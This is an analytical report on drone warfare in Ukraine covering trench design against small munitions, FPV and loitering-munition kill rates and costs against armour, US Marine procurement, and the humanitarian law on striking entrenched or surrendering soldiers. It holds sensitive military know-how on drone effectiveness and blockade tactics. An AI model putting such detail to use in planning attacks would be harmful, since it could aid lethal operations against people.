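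ICDS presents this mainly as a response to drones, but it also makes sense against heavier weapons. A glide bomb or a long artillery mission is worth using on a company dugout, but often not on a two-man hole, which the attacker must first find.

State contractors kept building to the old standards for a long time, often without consulting the troops who would live in the fortifications. When Russia attacked towards Kharkiv in May 2024, Ukrainian units had to abandon expensive border fortifications, many of them in places impossible to defend. The high command did not make a single agency, the State Special Transport Service, responsible for most construction until late that year.

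Much of the digging near the front is manual. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, quotes a Ukrainian veteran, Constantine Kalinovskiy, as saying that a proper bunker for a platoon takes eight people two weeks by hand (112 working days in total), or three people about three days with an excavator (about nine). Kalinovskiy raises money for excavators, so he has a reason to stress the difference, but it would still be large if he had exaggerated by half. On the Kharkiv front in 2024, Russian drones made heavy machinery too dangerous to use. ICDS therefore wants building kits with parts that weigh at most 10 to 15 kilograms, so that soldiers can carry them forward.

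ICDS also recommends protected entrances, internal divisions that stop blast and fragments from travelling along a trench, and more than one hidden exit. Small munitions exploit open entrances, which a thicker roof doesn't protect. Nets can stop a drone before it reaches an entrance or a supply road. They don't stop fragments if the warhead explodes in the netting, but an explosion outside is much less dangerous than one in the shelter.

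Combat commanders told ICDS that decoys should make up at least half of all positions. At Jajcay's hit rate of 43 percent, one hit takes an average of 2.3 drones. If half the positions are empty and the attacker cannot tell which, a hit on an occupied one takes about 4.7. But decoys probably don't fool a patient attacker for long, because nobody brings food to them. Watling describes Ukrainian units spending several days mapping where Russian soldiers move.

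Concealment has become at least as important as strength. Andrew Perpetua, an analyst quoted by CEPA, says that Ukraine's most effective fortifications rarely show up on satellite images. Watling says that after a successful assault, the fresh troops who take over should dig new posts and stay out of the captured ones. He does not say why, but the enemy presumably knows exactly where its old positions are.

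Some of the new requirements for trenches conflict. Wider trenches are easier to hit from above, and ICDS lists them among the things that drones have made vulnerable. But CEPA reports that Ukrainian troops now need wider, smoother trenches so that supply robots can get through.

### What small posts give up

Livingstone reports that twelve soldiers may hold five to ten kilometres of front. If they split into posts of three, there is one post every 1.25 to 2.5 kilometres. A rifleman can't reliably hit anyone at even a quarter of that distance, so the men in one post cannot protect the next with their own weapons. They depend on mines, drones and artillery to cover the ground between them, and may not even see an attack on their neighbours.

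ICDS advises linking each main position to its own alternative positions, but generally not to other main positions, so that an attacker who captures one can't work along the trench to the rest. Without a connecting trench, neighbours can't bring help under cover either. Three soldiers also have little chance of retaking a lost post, so a counterattack needs troops from farther back, who have to cross open ground.

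Watching for drones takes up soldiers too. In the seven-man section that Watling describes, three men and the commander watch for enemy infantry, while the other three watch the sky. Russian groups of two to five men slip between the posts and gather nearby, where they can disrupt supplies and keep the posts from helping each other. Watling blames the gaps partly on Ukraine's shortage of recruits, so drones are not their only cause. An army with plenty of infantry could place more small posts closer together, but it would have more people to feed and more movement for the enemy to see.

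A thinly held line can still stop an attack. CEPA describes drone footage from a field south of Novotoretske that suggests about 30 Russians died in a failed assault. John Spencer, a specialist in urban warfare, credited strong fortifications as well as the drones. This is only one success, and the winning side filmed it. Mykola Melnyk, a former Ukrainian officer, told CEPA that defence still needs a person or a constantly powered ground robot to keep watch, and that Ukraine is short of both. ICDS warns that without good surveillance and a quick response from other weapons, a fortification can trap its occupants.

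Small munitions therefore weaken a defence even when they can't break its shelters. They force soldiers to spread out and hide, so the garrison can no longer stop every small group that walks past. This effect is hard to measure because it leaves no wreckage.

### Whether the attacker has to destroy the position

Supporters of small munitions can reply that nobody needs to destroy a dugout if the men inside cannot leave it or receive food and ammunition. This is a good reply, partly because small warheads are effective against soldiers in the open. A few hundred grams of explosive and metal are enough to kill or wound a soldier carrying water to the dugout.

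According to ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, the Russian drone organisation Rubikon developed methods of striking supply traffic well behind the front in early 2025, during the fighting in Kursk. It aimed to "hollow out" Ukrainian positions by preventing supply and relief until Russian troops could surround or destroy the defenders. RBC-Ukraine reports that a sustained air blockade, combined with infiltration and attacks by many small groups, helped Russia advance towards Pokrovsk, Oleksandrivka and Huliaipole in the autumn.

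In that advance, Russia gained 8.8 square kilometres a day in October 2025, 21 in November and 15 in December. The air blockade is unlikely to have become more than twice as effective in a month, so weather, infantry numbers or earlier attrition probably explain much of the November jump. The totals also cover the whole front and every weapon, so while they are consistent with the reply, they can't show that isolation by drones was enough to take a position.

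Defenders have also kept supplies moving with ground robots, which CEPA reports now deliver about 90 percent of frontline supplies in the Pokrovsk sector. An attacker can destroy a robot with a small warhead, but the defender loses a machine instead of a driver and can send another. Evacuating the wounded and bringing in fresh soldiers is harder, so a blockade may exhaust a garrison long before it runs out of food.

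Isolation also leaves defenders alive. As long as they have a working radio, they can direct drones and artillery at anyone who approaches, and someone eventually has to enter the trench to find out whether they will fight. Isolation therefore works best for an army that can wait weeks or months and has infantry ready to move in. An attacker who needs the trench by the next day still needs a weapon that can break the dugout's roof or soldiers willing to enter it.

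## What small warheads do to armoured vehicles, and at what cost

Soldiers assaulting a trench are safer if an armoured carrier takes them most of the way, because its armour stops fragments. A tank also helps by firing into the position while they clear it and drawing fire away from them. Watling found that Ukrainian assault units want both. Small munitions are therefore more useful to a defender if they can stop vehicles before the infantry get out.

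### What a hit does to a tank

A tank's armour is thickest at the front, where its designers expected enemy fire, and much thinner on top and at the back. Most anti-armour warheads light enough for an FPV drone are shaped charges, which squeeze a metal lining into a thin, very fast jet. The jet can pierce thick steel, but it leaves a narrow hole and does serious harm only if it hits something important inside, such as the crew, the ammunition or the engine. If it doesn't, the tank may still be able to drive and shoot.

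Crews add protection to reduce the chance of an effective strike. A cage or screen can stop the drone short of the armour or set off the charge early, so that the jet has weakened by the time it hits. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (Borsari, 2026) also lists rubber layers and passengers with shotguns. Jammers reduce the number of radio-controlled drones that reach the vehicle.

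Russia's "turtle tanks" carry an extra protective metal shell over the whole vehicle, which restricts the turret so much that Ukrainian crews regard them as little more than self-propelled guns. Ukrainians prefer to hang the protection from the turret so that it can still turn.

A drone strike on a vehicle counts as a hit whatever damage it does, as a mission kill if the vehicle can no longer do its job, and as destruction if nobody will repair the vehicle. A tank that loses a track 500 metres from a trench is a mission kill because it is useless to that day's assault, but a recovery crew may tow it away at night and return it to service. Whether they can depends on who controls the ground around it and whether another drone arrives first.

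### Ten to fifteen launches, or ten to fifteen hits

Watling and Reynolds found that most FPV drones that hit armoured vehicles failed to destroy them. They put the share of all FPVs that reach their targets at 20 to 40 percent. If that rate holds for armour, fewer than 10 to 20 of every 100 drones launched at armoured vehicles destroy one, so destroying one vehicle takes more than five to ten drones. Vehicles with their own jammers would presumably take more.

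Borsari gives a higher number for the heavily modified vehicles that Russia uses in mechanised assaults. Ukrainian special operators showed him data in which it took an average of 10 to 15 FPV quadcopters to disable or destroy one. The number appears to count launches, since he uses it to explain why crews have to launch several drones at one target. The data are unpublished, and he does not say how many attacks they cover.

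Watling uses the same numbers to count hits, writing that suitably modified armour can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that crews can repair. At an arrival rate of 20 to 40 percent, 10 to 15 launches produce two to six hits, and 10 to 15 hits require 25 to 75 launches. Anyone who quotes "10 to 15 drones per tank" without specifying launches or hits could therefore be wrong by a factor of five or more.

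The two findings still seem to disagree about how many hits a modified vehicle can take. Part of the gap may come from how they classify outcomes, since a tank that has to be towed home is disabled in Borsari's count but has survived in Watling's. Watling was also describing Ukrainian practice, while Borsari's data cover Russian vehicles, and nobody has tested the two sets of modifications side by side. Finally, Watling says that armour *can* survive this many hits, not that it does so on average.

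His best example is a Ukrainian platoon that had operated four captured Russian tanks for over a year. The crews said drones hit them two to 12 times per operation. The tanks were still in good condition, though the crews regularly had to replace the armour. This is good evidence that a small warhead often fails against a well-prepared tank, but this platoon's tanks had survived, and crews whose tanks burned on the second hit would have given a different account.

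*Russia's New Tank Tactic* (Axe, 2025) cites another count, by the reporter David Hambling, who used one Ukrainian drone brigade's official figures for March 2025 to calculate that it flew about seven sorties for each target destroyed. The figure is hard to compare with the others because the targets were not all vehicles and some of the sorties were by reusable bomber drones. It does suggest that even a specialist unit flies many missions for each target it destroys.

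Ease of repair affects which tanks commanders want. Western tanks protect their crews well, but Ukrainian officers told Watling that they are too heavy and too hard to fix, so the number available drops quickly once fighting starts. Commanders struggle to find a task worth risking a tank for if it will then spend weeks in a workshop. A drone that only damages a tank can therefore keep it out of action for a long time.

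### Few tanks to hit

Although armour can absorb many drones, Watling reports that Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front line between 1 and 24 August 2025. In May 2023, the count was 470 on the southern axis alone.

The comparison is rough because a tank under a net may escape detection, and crews have become much better at hiding. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes a Ukrainian T-72 near Kharkiv that stays under webbing and serves as a fixed gun, because its commander thinks FPVs would hit any vehicle that entered an open field. But better hiding is unlikely to explain all of a twentyfold drop, especially since the later count covers more of the front.

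Tank losses have fallen too. Online.UA's *The era of Russian tanks is finally coming to an end* reports that Richard Vereker, who counts losses from public photographs and videos, found 278 Russian tanks lost in March 2022, 14 in January 2026 and five in February. Russia was more likely exposing very few tanks than fielding safer ones, though Vereker says he does not know why the losses dropped so far.

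Russia could also be running short of armoured vehicles. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* cites a count by Oryx, a group that identifies wrecks from images, of 4,030 Russian tanks and 8,833 other armoured fighting vehicles lost by 1 June 2025. The article attributes Russia's inability to mass its armour to both these losses and drones. But Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Russia still has vehicles to send. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 11, 2025* describes leaked factory plans for more than 2,000 modernised tanks between 2026 and 2036. So Russia is probably choosing to hold back at least some of its armour.

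That choice makes sense given the prices. At Jajcay's figure of $500 per sortie, 75 FPVs cost $37,500, while a modern tank costs millions. The defender can afford dozens of failed attempts, provided there are enough drones and crews within reach. Mines and artillery also destroy the columns that do appear, so drones are only part of the reason tanks stay away. Watling adds that large armoured formations need complicated logistics, which are difficult to manage when the enemy can watch every road.

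When attackers don't use tanks, troops in a trench face a different kind of attack. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian offensive north of Sloviansk that advanced 10 to 15 kilometres, mainly through small groups slipping between enemy positions. It reports no sign of manoeuvre warfare and describes similar Russian methods near Dobropillia.

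Russia still uses armour. Watling notes that it used more after August 2025, in planned attacks rather than routinely. *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways* (Axe, 2026) reports that nine hours of fog on 13 November 2026 halved the number of Ukrainian drone sorties in part of Donetsk region, and that Russian vehicles and infantry used the fog as cover to advance. Even with half the usual drone sorties, the Ukrainians spotted one column of infantry fighting vehicles with added armour about 14 kilometres short of the contested zone, and Axe writes that it had no chance of success.

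Ukrainian units have also started attacking with tanks again. The 5th Heavy Mechanized Brigade went first with old German Leopard 1s, and others followed, some escorted by friendly drones (Axe, 2026, *Drones turned tanks into prey*). In October 2026 a tank covered in spikes and an American-made Bradley carrier came back from an attack under Russian drone fire, which Axe (2026, *Ukraine sent a spiked tank and a Bradley into Russian drone fire*) credits to both the spikes and the escorting drones. *Pribloškė net karo ekspertus*, a New York Times report by Meheut and Konovalova republished in Lithuanian, describes two Ukrainian tanks that kept rolling towards a front-line village as drones struck their hulls.

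These are individual attacks, and reporters hear less about the ones that fail. The reported attacks fit Watling's account that armour works when used in platoons, with preparation and a repair crew waiting. They are not evidence that the massed columns of 2022 will return.

### A worked example of cost

A commander choosing between many cheap drones and fewer expensive ones needs to know the cost per result as well as per munition. Borsari's paper sets out the full calculation, including its assumptions, for an ordinary FPV quadcopter at €1,000 and a purpose-built loitering munition at €35,000.

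The model estimates the chance that one launch produces a mission kill by multiplying the probabilities of each step in the attack. The munition has to work, get past jammers and other defences, and hit the vehicle, and then its warhead has to disable the vehicle. With invented numbers, a drone that gets through 60 percent of the time, hits 70 percent of the time once through, and disables half the vehicles it hits would succeed on 21 percent of launches.

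Borsari estimated the inputs from interviews, combat footage and other public information, and calls them notional. Against a standard armoured vehicle with no defences against drones, the FPV hits 72 percent of the time and disables the vehicle 50 percent of the time. The more expensive purpose-built munition hits 91 percent of the time and disables the vehicle about 81 percent of the time. On these estimates, about 69 percent of FPV hits disable the vehicle, compared with 89 percent for the purpose-built munition. The latter's advantage therefore comes about equally from hitting more often and from disabling the vehicle more often when it hits.

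Against a vehicle with added protection, supported by jammers and weapons that shoot drones down, the average chance of a mission kill falls to 0.19 for the FPV and 0.47 for the purpose-built munition, according to the paper's annex. The main text wrongly gives these averages as almost two in five and one in three, which would make the FPV the better weapon. The annex must be right, because its numbers match the simulation results and the percentage drops reported elsewhere in the paper.

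Borsari then simulated campaigns of 1,000 attacks against protected vehicles. FPVs disabled about 140 vehicles in an unfavourable campaign and 244 in a favourable one; the purpose-built munitions disabled about 430 and 507. He takes the expensive munitions' narrower range as a sign that they are more predictable. This reasoning is nearly circular, since he assumed that FPV performance varies more. He acknowledges that this assumption needs regular checking, because some Western munitions have performed badly in Ukraine and sturdier FPVs are now available.

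To estimate the budget, he assumes that a brigade-level operation must disable 450 armoured vehicles. To be cautious, he uses success rates of 0.14 for the FPV and 0.44 for the purpose-built munition instead of the averages. Only a tenth of campaigns would do worse than these rates. He then divides 450 by each rate to get the number of attacks.

| Against protected vehicles | FPV drone | Purpose-built munition |
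|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a mission kill per attack | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Cautious planning value | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Attacks needed for 450 vehicles, cautious value | About 3,210 | About 1,020 |
| Price of each munition | €1,000 | €35,000 |
| Total for munitions | €3.2 million | €35.8 million |
| Cost per disabled vehicle | About €7,100 | About €79,500 |

The better munition succeeds about three times as often as the FPV but costs 35 times as much, so each vehicle it disables costs about eleven times as much. Counting purchase price alone, it would have to sell for about €3,100 to match the FPV's cost per disabled vehicle.

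Borsari's own field data suggest that he assumed too high a success rate for FPVs. If a heavily modified vehicle takes 10 to 15 drones, the success rate is between 7 and 10 percent, and 450 vehicles would need 4,500 to 6,750 FPVs. These would cost €4.5 million to €6.75 million, still far less than purpose-built munitions. FPVs would also remain cheaper at a higher unit price. AFCEA, an American defence electronics association, puts small drones at $100 to $1,000 in Ukraine and up to $2,000 in the United States. At $2,000 per FPV, Borsari's cautious campaign would cost about $6.4 million with FPVs, compared with $41.9 million with purpose-built munitions.

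The costs would match only if the FPV's success rate fell to about one launch in 80. That could happen where jamming stops nearly every radio-controlled drone, but a buyer there should also consider fibre-optic drones, which the model does not treat separately.

### What the model leaves out

The totals cover only the cost of munitions. Borsari leaves out pilots, batteries, vehicles and workshops, although a force that flies 3,210 attacks needs more of them than one that flies 1,020. He also holds the enemy's countermeasures roughly constant, but in Ukraine both sides change them continually. A jammer that works against one model of drone could make a whole stockpile of that model useless.

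The model also leaves out repair. It counts a vehicle as finished once a munition disables it, but some of the 450 would return to the fight and need disabling again. This could favour the purpose-built munition if its warhead damages more vehicles beyond repair, but nobody has published figures showing that it does.

The model covers only armoured vehicles, so its probabilities do not apply to infantry in dugouts. It also does not compare either munition with artillery, which stopped three tanks in two minutes in one of Watling and Reynolds's examples. Borsari assumes that enemy defences have limited both artillery and air support, which excludes the main alternatives to these munitions.

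The cost comparison also omits time, which is probably important to a defender. Suppose a carrier full of infantry will reach a trench in a few minutes and the defenders can make only three attempts to stop it. If each attempt is independent and succeeds at the average rate for its weapon, three FPVs have a 47 percent chance of disabling the carrier and three purpose-built munitions have an 85 percent chance. To be 90 percent sure, the defenders would need 11 FPVs or four purpose-built munitions. Eleven FPVs are still much cheaper, but not every platoon has 11 ready to fly, or enough pilots and free radio frequencies to use them in time.

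### When the dearer munition is worth buying

Borsari's main argument for the expensive weapon is about transport. Ukrainian crews receive a steady supply of drones by road, so they can make up for failures by using more drones. A Marine battalion on a remote Pacific island, or British marines in the far north of Europe, might have to bring everything by ship or aircraft while under attack.

By his figures, disabling a vehicle takes about 7.1 FPVs or 2.3 purpose-built munitions. If both kinds cost the same to deliver, the purpose-built munition becomes the cheaper choice once delivery costs more than about €15,000 per munition. Hardly any supply run in Ukraine could cost that much per drone, but a contested flight to an island might, particularly if the enemy sometimes shoots down the aircraft. The estimate also assumes that the two weigh about the same. A purpose-built munition more than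 three times as heavy as an FPV would not reduce the total weight to be transported.

The US Marine Corps has chosen to pay more for its loitering munitions. Its Organic Precision Fires-Light programme is meant to give rifle squads and platoons a munition that they can carry on foot and use against targets out of sight. According to Defense Daily, the Corps selected three types in April 2024: Anduril's Bolt-M, Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 and AeroVironment's Switchblade. In December 2025 it announced production contracts for the Bolt-M and Rogue 1.

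Teledyne FLIR received a $42.5 million contract for more than 600 Rogue 1s (Seapower, *Teledyne FLIR Defense Awarded $42.5M Contract for U.S. Marine Corps Drones*, 2025). Anduril received a $23.9 million contract for more than 600 Bolt-Ms, with deliveries until April 2027 (ASDNews, *Anduril Awarded $23.9M Contract for USMC Organic Precision Fires-Light Program*, 2026). That is at most about $71,000 for each Rogue 1 and $40,000 for each Bolt-M. Both contracts include ground equipment, and Teledyne's also includes training kits, so these are not unit prices. The Bolt-M figure is close to the $41,000 in Borsari's model, but the Rogue 1 may well cost more than that.

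Together, the contracts cover a little over 1,200 munitions, slightly more than a brigade-level campaign would use in Borsari's model. The same $66.4 million would buy about 55,000 FPVs at his price of roughly $1,200 each, but the Marines would also need enough pilots to fly them and a way to transport them.

The higher price covers thermal cameras, software that locks onto a target, and navigation along a planned route. The Rogue 1 can also return for reuse if its operator calls off the attack, which makes patrols that find nothing much cheaper. Teledyne says the Rogue 1 has done well in exercises against stationary and moving armour and against people on foot, and Anduril reports hundreds of successful test flights. These are the manufacturers' own claims, and neither company gives a hit rate or the share of hits that disabled a vehicle.

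The Marine Corps finished its operational tests of OPF-Light by April 2026. The tests covered everything from planning to identifying the target, but the engagements were simulated (Vander Velde, 2026, *Marine Corps Completes the Early Capability Release of OPF-Light*). They therefore show that Marines can operate the system, but not how often its warhead stops a protected vehicle.

The price per round understates what such a weapon costs to keep in service. Jones (2026), in *U.S. Marine Corps launches kamikaze drone program for frontline units*, reports plans for a support contract worth $50 million to $75 million and lasting up to five years. Only part of that money would go to the munitions, because the contract would also cover howitzers, radars and fire-control software.

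The Marine Corps means these squad-level munitions to complement other systems, according to Major Jesse Hume of the programme office, as *On the Frontlines of Precision* (Vander Velde, 2025) reports. In April 2026 the Corps asked companies for ideas for a separate munition, Organic Precision Fires-Medium, with greater range and lethality. *Portfolio Acquisition Executive Marine Corps seeks information on Organic Precision Fires* (PAE Marine Corps, 2026) describes it as an anti-armour and anti-materiel weapon, with prototype awards planned for the 2027 financial year. The request suggests that the Corps does not consider its squad-level munition enough against tanks.

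The Pentagon is also pursuing cheap drones. According to DroneXL (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants hundreds of thousands of armed one-way drones ready for combat by 2027. Army units supplied over secure roads could use them much as Ukrainian brigades do, and leave the $40,000 munitions to troops who have to carry everything they fire.

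## What humanitarian law requires of an attack on entrenched soldiers

International humanitarian law lets an attacker kill an enemy soldier in a trench whether he is shooting, eating or asleep, without first warning him or offering him a chance to surrender. He becomes protected, or hors de combat (out of the fight), once he clearly surrenders or once wounds or sickness leave him unable to defend himself. A howitzer crew ten kilometres away rarely sees this happen, but a pilot watching through a munition's camera sometimes does and must then spare him.

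### The rules and the states they bind

The fullest statement of these rules is in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I.

| Rule | What it requires | Articles | Also custom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians | 48, 51, 52 | Yes |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage | 51, 57 | Yes |
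| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target proves to be protected | 57 | Yes, in slightly narrower words |
| Persons hors de combat | Do not attack anyone who is in enemy hands, clearly surrendering, or incapacitated by wounds or sickness | 41 | Yes |
| Quarter | Never order or threaten that there will be no survivors, or fight on that basis | 40 | Yes |
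| Weapons review | Determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | 36 | Disputed |

By June 2025, 175 states had joined Protocol I, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Russia and Ukraine are both parties. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, so it did not bind any of the three main belligerents in the war that began in February 2026. All three are parties to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which 196 states have ratified (Wikipedia's *List of parties to the Geneva Conventions*), but those deal mostly with people who are already wounded, captured or living under occupation.

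Customary law fills most of the gap because it binds even states that never joined the treaty. It consists of rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as law. The standard reference, a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists every rule in the table except weapons review as customary in both civil wars and wars between states. The protection of soldiers who surrender is older than the Protocol. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), published on West Point's law-of-war blog Articles of War, traces it to the Hague Regulations of 1907. Article 3 of all four 1949 Conventions also applies in civil wars. It requires humane treatment of fighters who have laid down their arms or can no longer fight because of wounds or sickness, as the ICRC's *Commentary of 2016 Article 3* (2016) explains.

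The customary rule, as usually worded, protects a person whom the attacker has recognised as hors de combat. The Protocol also protects a person whom the attacker *should* have recognised as hors de combat in the circumstances. An operator who attacks by video without looking closely therefore has a better defence under the customary rule, though a court might interpret both rules the same way.

### One trench, three soldiers

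Suppose a munition is circling over a trench in open country, with no civilians nearby. The operator can see three enemy soldiers. None is a medic, and one has a leg wound.

| What the operator sees | Lawful targets | What to do in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All three are holding rifles, and the wounded man is limping | All three, because a wound does not protect a man who can still fight | Confirm that they are enemy soldiers |
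| The wounded man collapses and lies still | The other two | Keep watching if possible, since he may be unconscious or only taking cover |
| The second man drops his rifle and raises both hands | Only the third | Check that he has stopped fighting and is not running away |
| The third man goes on shooting from beside them | The third, although the blast may reach all of them | Wait, or find an angle or weapon that spares the other two, if that is feasible |
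| The third man runs to the rear | The third, because retreat is not surrender | Check that he has not surrendered too |
| The second man picks up his rifle again and aims it | The second and the third | None needed |

The rules on doubt protect soldiers less than civilians. If an attacker cannot tell whether someone is a civilian, the Protocol requires him to assume that the person is. It does not require him to assume that a soldier lying still is badly hurt. As Articles of War explains, a soldier who wants to surrender must show his intention unambiguously, and his enemy need not presume it.

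The operator still may not shoot first and study the video later. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the Protocol does not prohibit the attack, and the Protocol prohibits attacking persons hors de combat. Another look is clearly feasible if the munition has twenty minutes of battery left and nobody is under fire. It may not be if the battery is nearly flat or the third man is shooting at infantry crossing open ground.

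The case in the fourth row of the table is the hardest. Article 41 forbids making the wounded man or the surrendering man "the object of attack". An operator who aims at the third man does not make the other two the object of attack, even if he expects the blast to reach them. The proportionality rule limits incidental harm, but its text mentions only civilians. The ICRC and some scholars argue that wounded soldiers should count as well, while others read the text literally.

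On the literal reading, the proportionality rule would let the operator kill two protected men to reach one who is still fighting. That is hard to reconcile with the duty in the 1949 Geneva Conventions to respect and protect the wounded, so the ICRC's reading seems better. The disagreement matters most when the third man endangers someone. If he is only sitting with his rifle, the operator can wait for him to move around the next bend.

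These rules do not require the operator to offer the soldiers a chance to surrender if none of them has signalled a wish to do so. Article 42 of the Protocol requires such an offer to aircrew who have parachuted from an aircraft in distress and landed in enemy territory, unless they are clearly engaging in a hostile act. The Protocol has no equivalent rule for infantry.

### Surrendering to a drone

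Ukraine has invited Russian soldiers to surrender to drones since 2022, through a project called "I Want to Live". Articles of War describes the project's instruction video, in which a soldier arranges a meeting place through a hotline and waits there for a quadcopter. When it arrives, he keeps looking at it and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, and then flies it towards Ukrainian troops while the soldier follows.

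By February 2023 the project had received 1.2 million enquiries, but Ukraine had publicly confirmed only one surrender to a drone. By August 2024 the hotline had reportedly arranged more than 4,000 surrenders, according to DroneXL (2024), which gives no figure for how many involved a drone. In the 2026 operation that Zelensky described, the defenders reportedly surrendered to drones and ground robots with no infantry present.

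Following a drone across open ground to surrender is dangerous, partly because the soldier's own side may be watching. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* relays a Ukrainian military account that a Russian drone dropped an explosive on a man before he could complete his surrender. The Ukrainian defence portal Militarnyi said such cases were not isolated. These accounts come from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in showing that Russia treats its soldiers badly.

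The legal debate over whether soldiers can surrender to an aircraft predates quadcopters. One view is that nobody on the ground can do so, because surrender ends with the captor taking the prisoner into custody, which an aircrew cannot do. The crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq acted on this view when they killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that the men were still valid targets. The predominant view is that the possibility of surrender depends on the circumstances, particularly whether the attacker can feasibly accept it.

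In the Articles of War piece, Majors William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, both US military lawyers, take the second view. They compare the operator in the Ukrainian scheme to a lone infantryman sent to meet a group of Russians and walk them back. Few would deny that the Russians had surrendered once they obeyed him. They add that a captor does not need to be armed, since twenty soldiers could surrender to a medic.

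The case for a valid surrender is weaker when an attack munition happens upon a soldier than when the meeting is planned. Buchan's *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* proposes three tests: whether the person has done something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight, whether the enemy could reasonably be expected to notice, and whether he has submitted unconditionally to the captor's authority. A man who drops his rifle and raises his hands under an FPV drone passes the first test, and he passes the second if the drone's picture is clear enough. The third is uncertain because the pilot has no loudspeaker, may have only a few minutes of battery, and cannot escort him.

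Even so, the pilot should hold fire. Article 41 lists being "in the power of an adverse Party" and clearly expressing an intention to surrender as separate grounds for protection, so a soldier who surrenders is protected even before being taken into custody. The same article requires captors who cannot evacuate prisoners because of unusual combat conditions to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety, so being unable to hold prisoners does not justify killing them.

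American doctrine is less clear, because a lawyer could cite the US Defense Department's manual either to justify the strike or to argue that it is forbidden. The manual says that an offer of surrender takes effect only where the enemy can feasibly accept it, but also that an army may not refuse an offer because guarding or caring for prisoners would be inconvenient or impractical.

The best objection to holding fire is that soldiers would learn to raise their hands whenever a drone appeared and return to their rifles when it left. The Protocol partly addresses this. A surrendering soldier loses protection if he does anything hostile or tries to escape, and the Protocol prohibits killing, wounding or capturing an enemy by faking surrender. But someone who raises his hands only until the drone's battery runs out, and hurts nobody, is hard to deter. In that case the attacker usually loses one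 strike, worth about $500 at Jajcay's price. If attackers using drones never accepted surrender, soldiers who mainly face drones would have no reason to stop fighting.

The pilot's restraint also achieves little if another crew then attacks the surrendering soldier. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, in DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, divide surrender into attempted, processing and completed phases, with different limits on the use of force in each. A soldier following a quadcopter to enemy lines is in the processing phase, possibly for hours, and other units have to be told about him. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask whether his captors would also have to drop food or shelter to him if he could not reach their lines for a long time. That seems more practical now than it did in 2023, because heavy bomber drones deliver nearly everything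 that some Ukrainian infantry eat.

### Second strikes and the wounded

Humanitarian law allows an attacker to strike a dugout again if it still shelters soldiers who can fight, and small warheads often make this necessary. But after the first strike, more of the people inside are likely to be protected from attack.

Small warheads usually leave survivors. In the Kherson area, where Russian drones have systematically attacked civilians since July 2024, Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 people killed and 1,405 injured up to 10 March 2025 (Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, *They are hunting us*, 2025). That is about one death for every ten people injured. The ratio for soldiers will differ, since they wear body armour but wait much longer for a surgeon, and the total includes light injuries. Still, an attacker who hits a trench with a small warhead should expect to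 find wounded soldiers in it.

Crews often film a strike with a second drone because their superiors want proof of the result. A commander deciding whether to attack again may therefore see fairly clearly what the first strike did, and the explosion may also have torn away netting that hid a soldier. If the footage shows that he is unconscious or unable to hold a weapon, the commander should recognise him as hors de combat.

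Nobody can see soldiers under a roof or in smoke. Shots from the position show that someone there is still fighting. Silence is much harder to interpret, because the men inside may be dead, dying, or holding fire on orders. The law requires whatever checks are feasible, though not certainty. One such check is to leave a reconnaissance drone overhead for a while before using another munition.

A commander could get into more serious trouble with a standing order to send a second munition into every position crews hit, regardless of what the camera shows. That would come close to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which Article 40 prohibits. It would be lawful to order crews to strike again only if someone is still fighting.

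Legal protection for people who help the wounded depends on their role. Military medics who do only medical work are protected unless they step outside that role to harm the enemy. An ordinary rifleman who drags a wounded man to safety is generally still a combatant, but the wounded man may be protected, and a warhead that kills the rifleman will probably hit him too. A drone crew that leaves a wounded man alive as bait for his comrades is therefore likely to attack someone it must spare.

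Ground robots complicate this further. A medical vehicle is specially protected if it does exclusively medical work, but many of these robots take ammunition forward and bring casualties back. The robot is an ordinary military target on the way out, and its status on the way back is arguable. A badly wounded man lying on it is protected either way.

Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025) lists attacks on the wounded, on prisoners and on people who have clearly surrendered among the typical violations in this kind of warfare. The list does not show how often they happen. The best-documented follow-up strikes hit civilians and those who came to treat them. In November 2024 a drone badly injured a man on a moped in the village of Stanislav. The UN commission found that a drone dropped two bombs on an ambulance after its crew had begun treating him. The Kharkiv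 Human Rights Protection Group reports an attack on an ambulance in the same village on 13 November, apparently the same attack.

### Why a trench is easier than a village

In a front-line trench in open country, soldiers are fairly easy to tell from civilians. Nearly everyone there belongs to the armed forces, and all members of the armed forces are combatants except medics and chaplains. The attacker does not need to know what each man is doing. If no civilians are near enough to be hurt, there is no civilian harm to weigh under the proportionality rule. The difficult judgements are about who has surrendered and who can no longer fight.

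In a village, the attacker has to identify civilians first. Soldiers now live in basements and move in ones and twos, so from above a rifleman carrying a sack of food may look much like a resident carrying one. When in doubt, the Protocol requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house is not in military use. A munition that can circle gives the attacker more time to watch, which helps because someone who stays with an armed group for an hour is easier to classify than someone seen briefly crossing a yard.

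The Protocol requires attackers to give effective warning when an attack may affect civilians and circumstances allow. Civilians who stay after a warning are still protected, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Along the Dnipro River, those who remain are mainly older people with nowhere to go and people caring for relatives.

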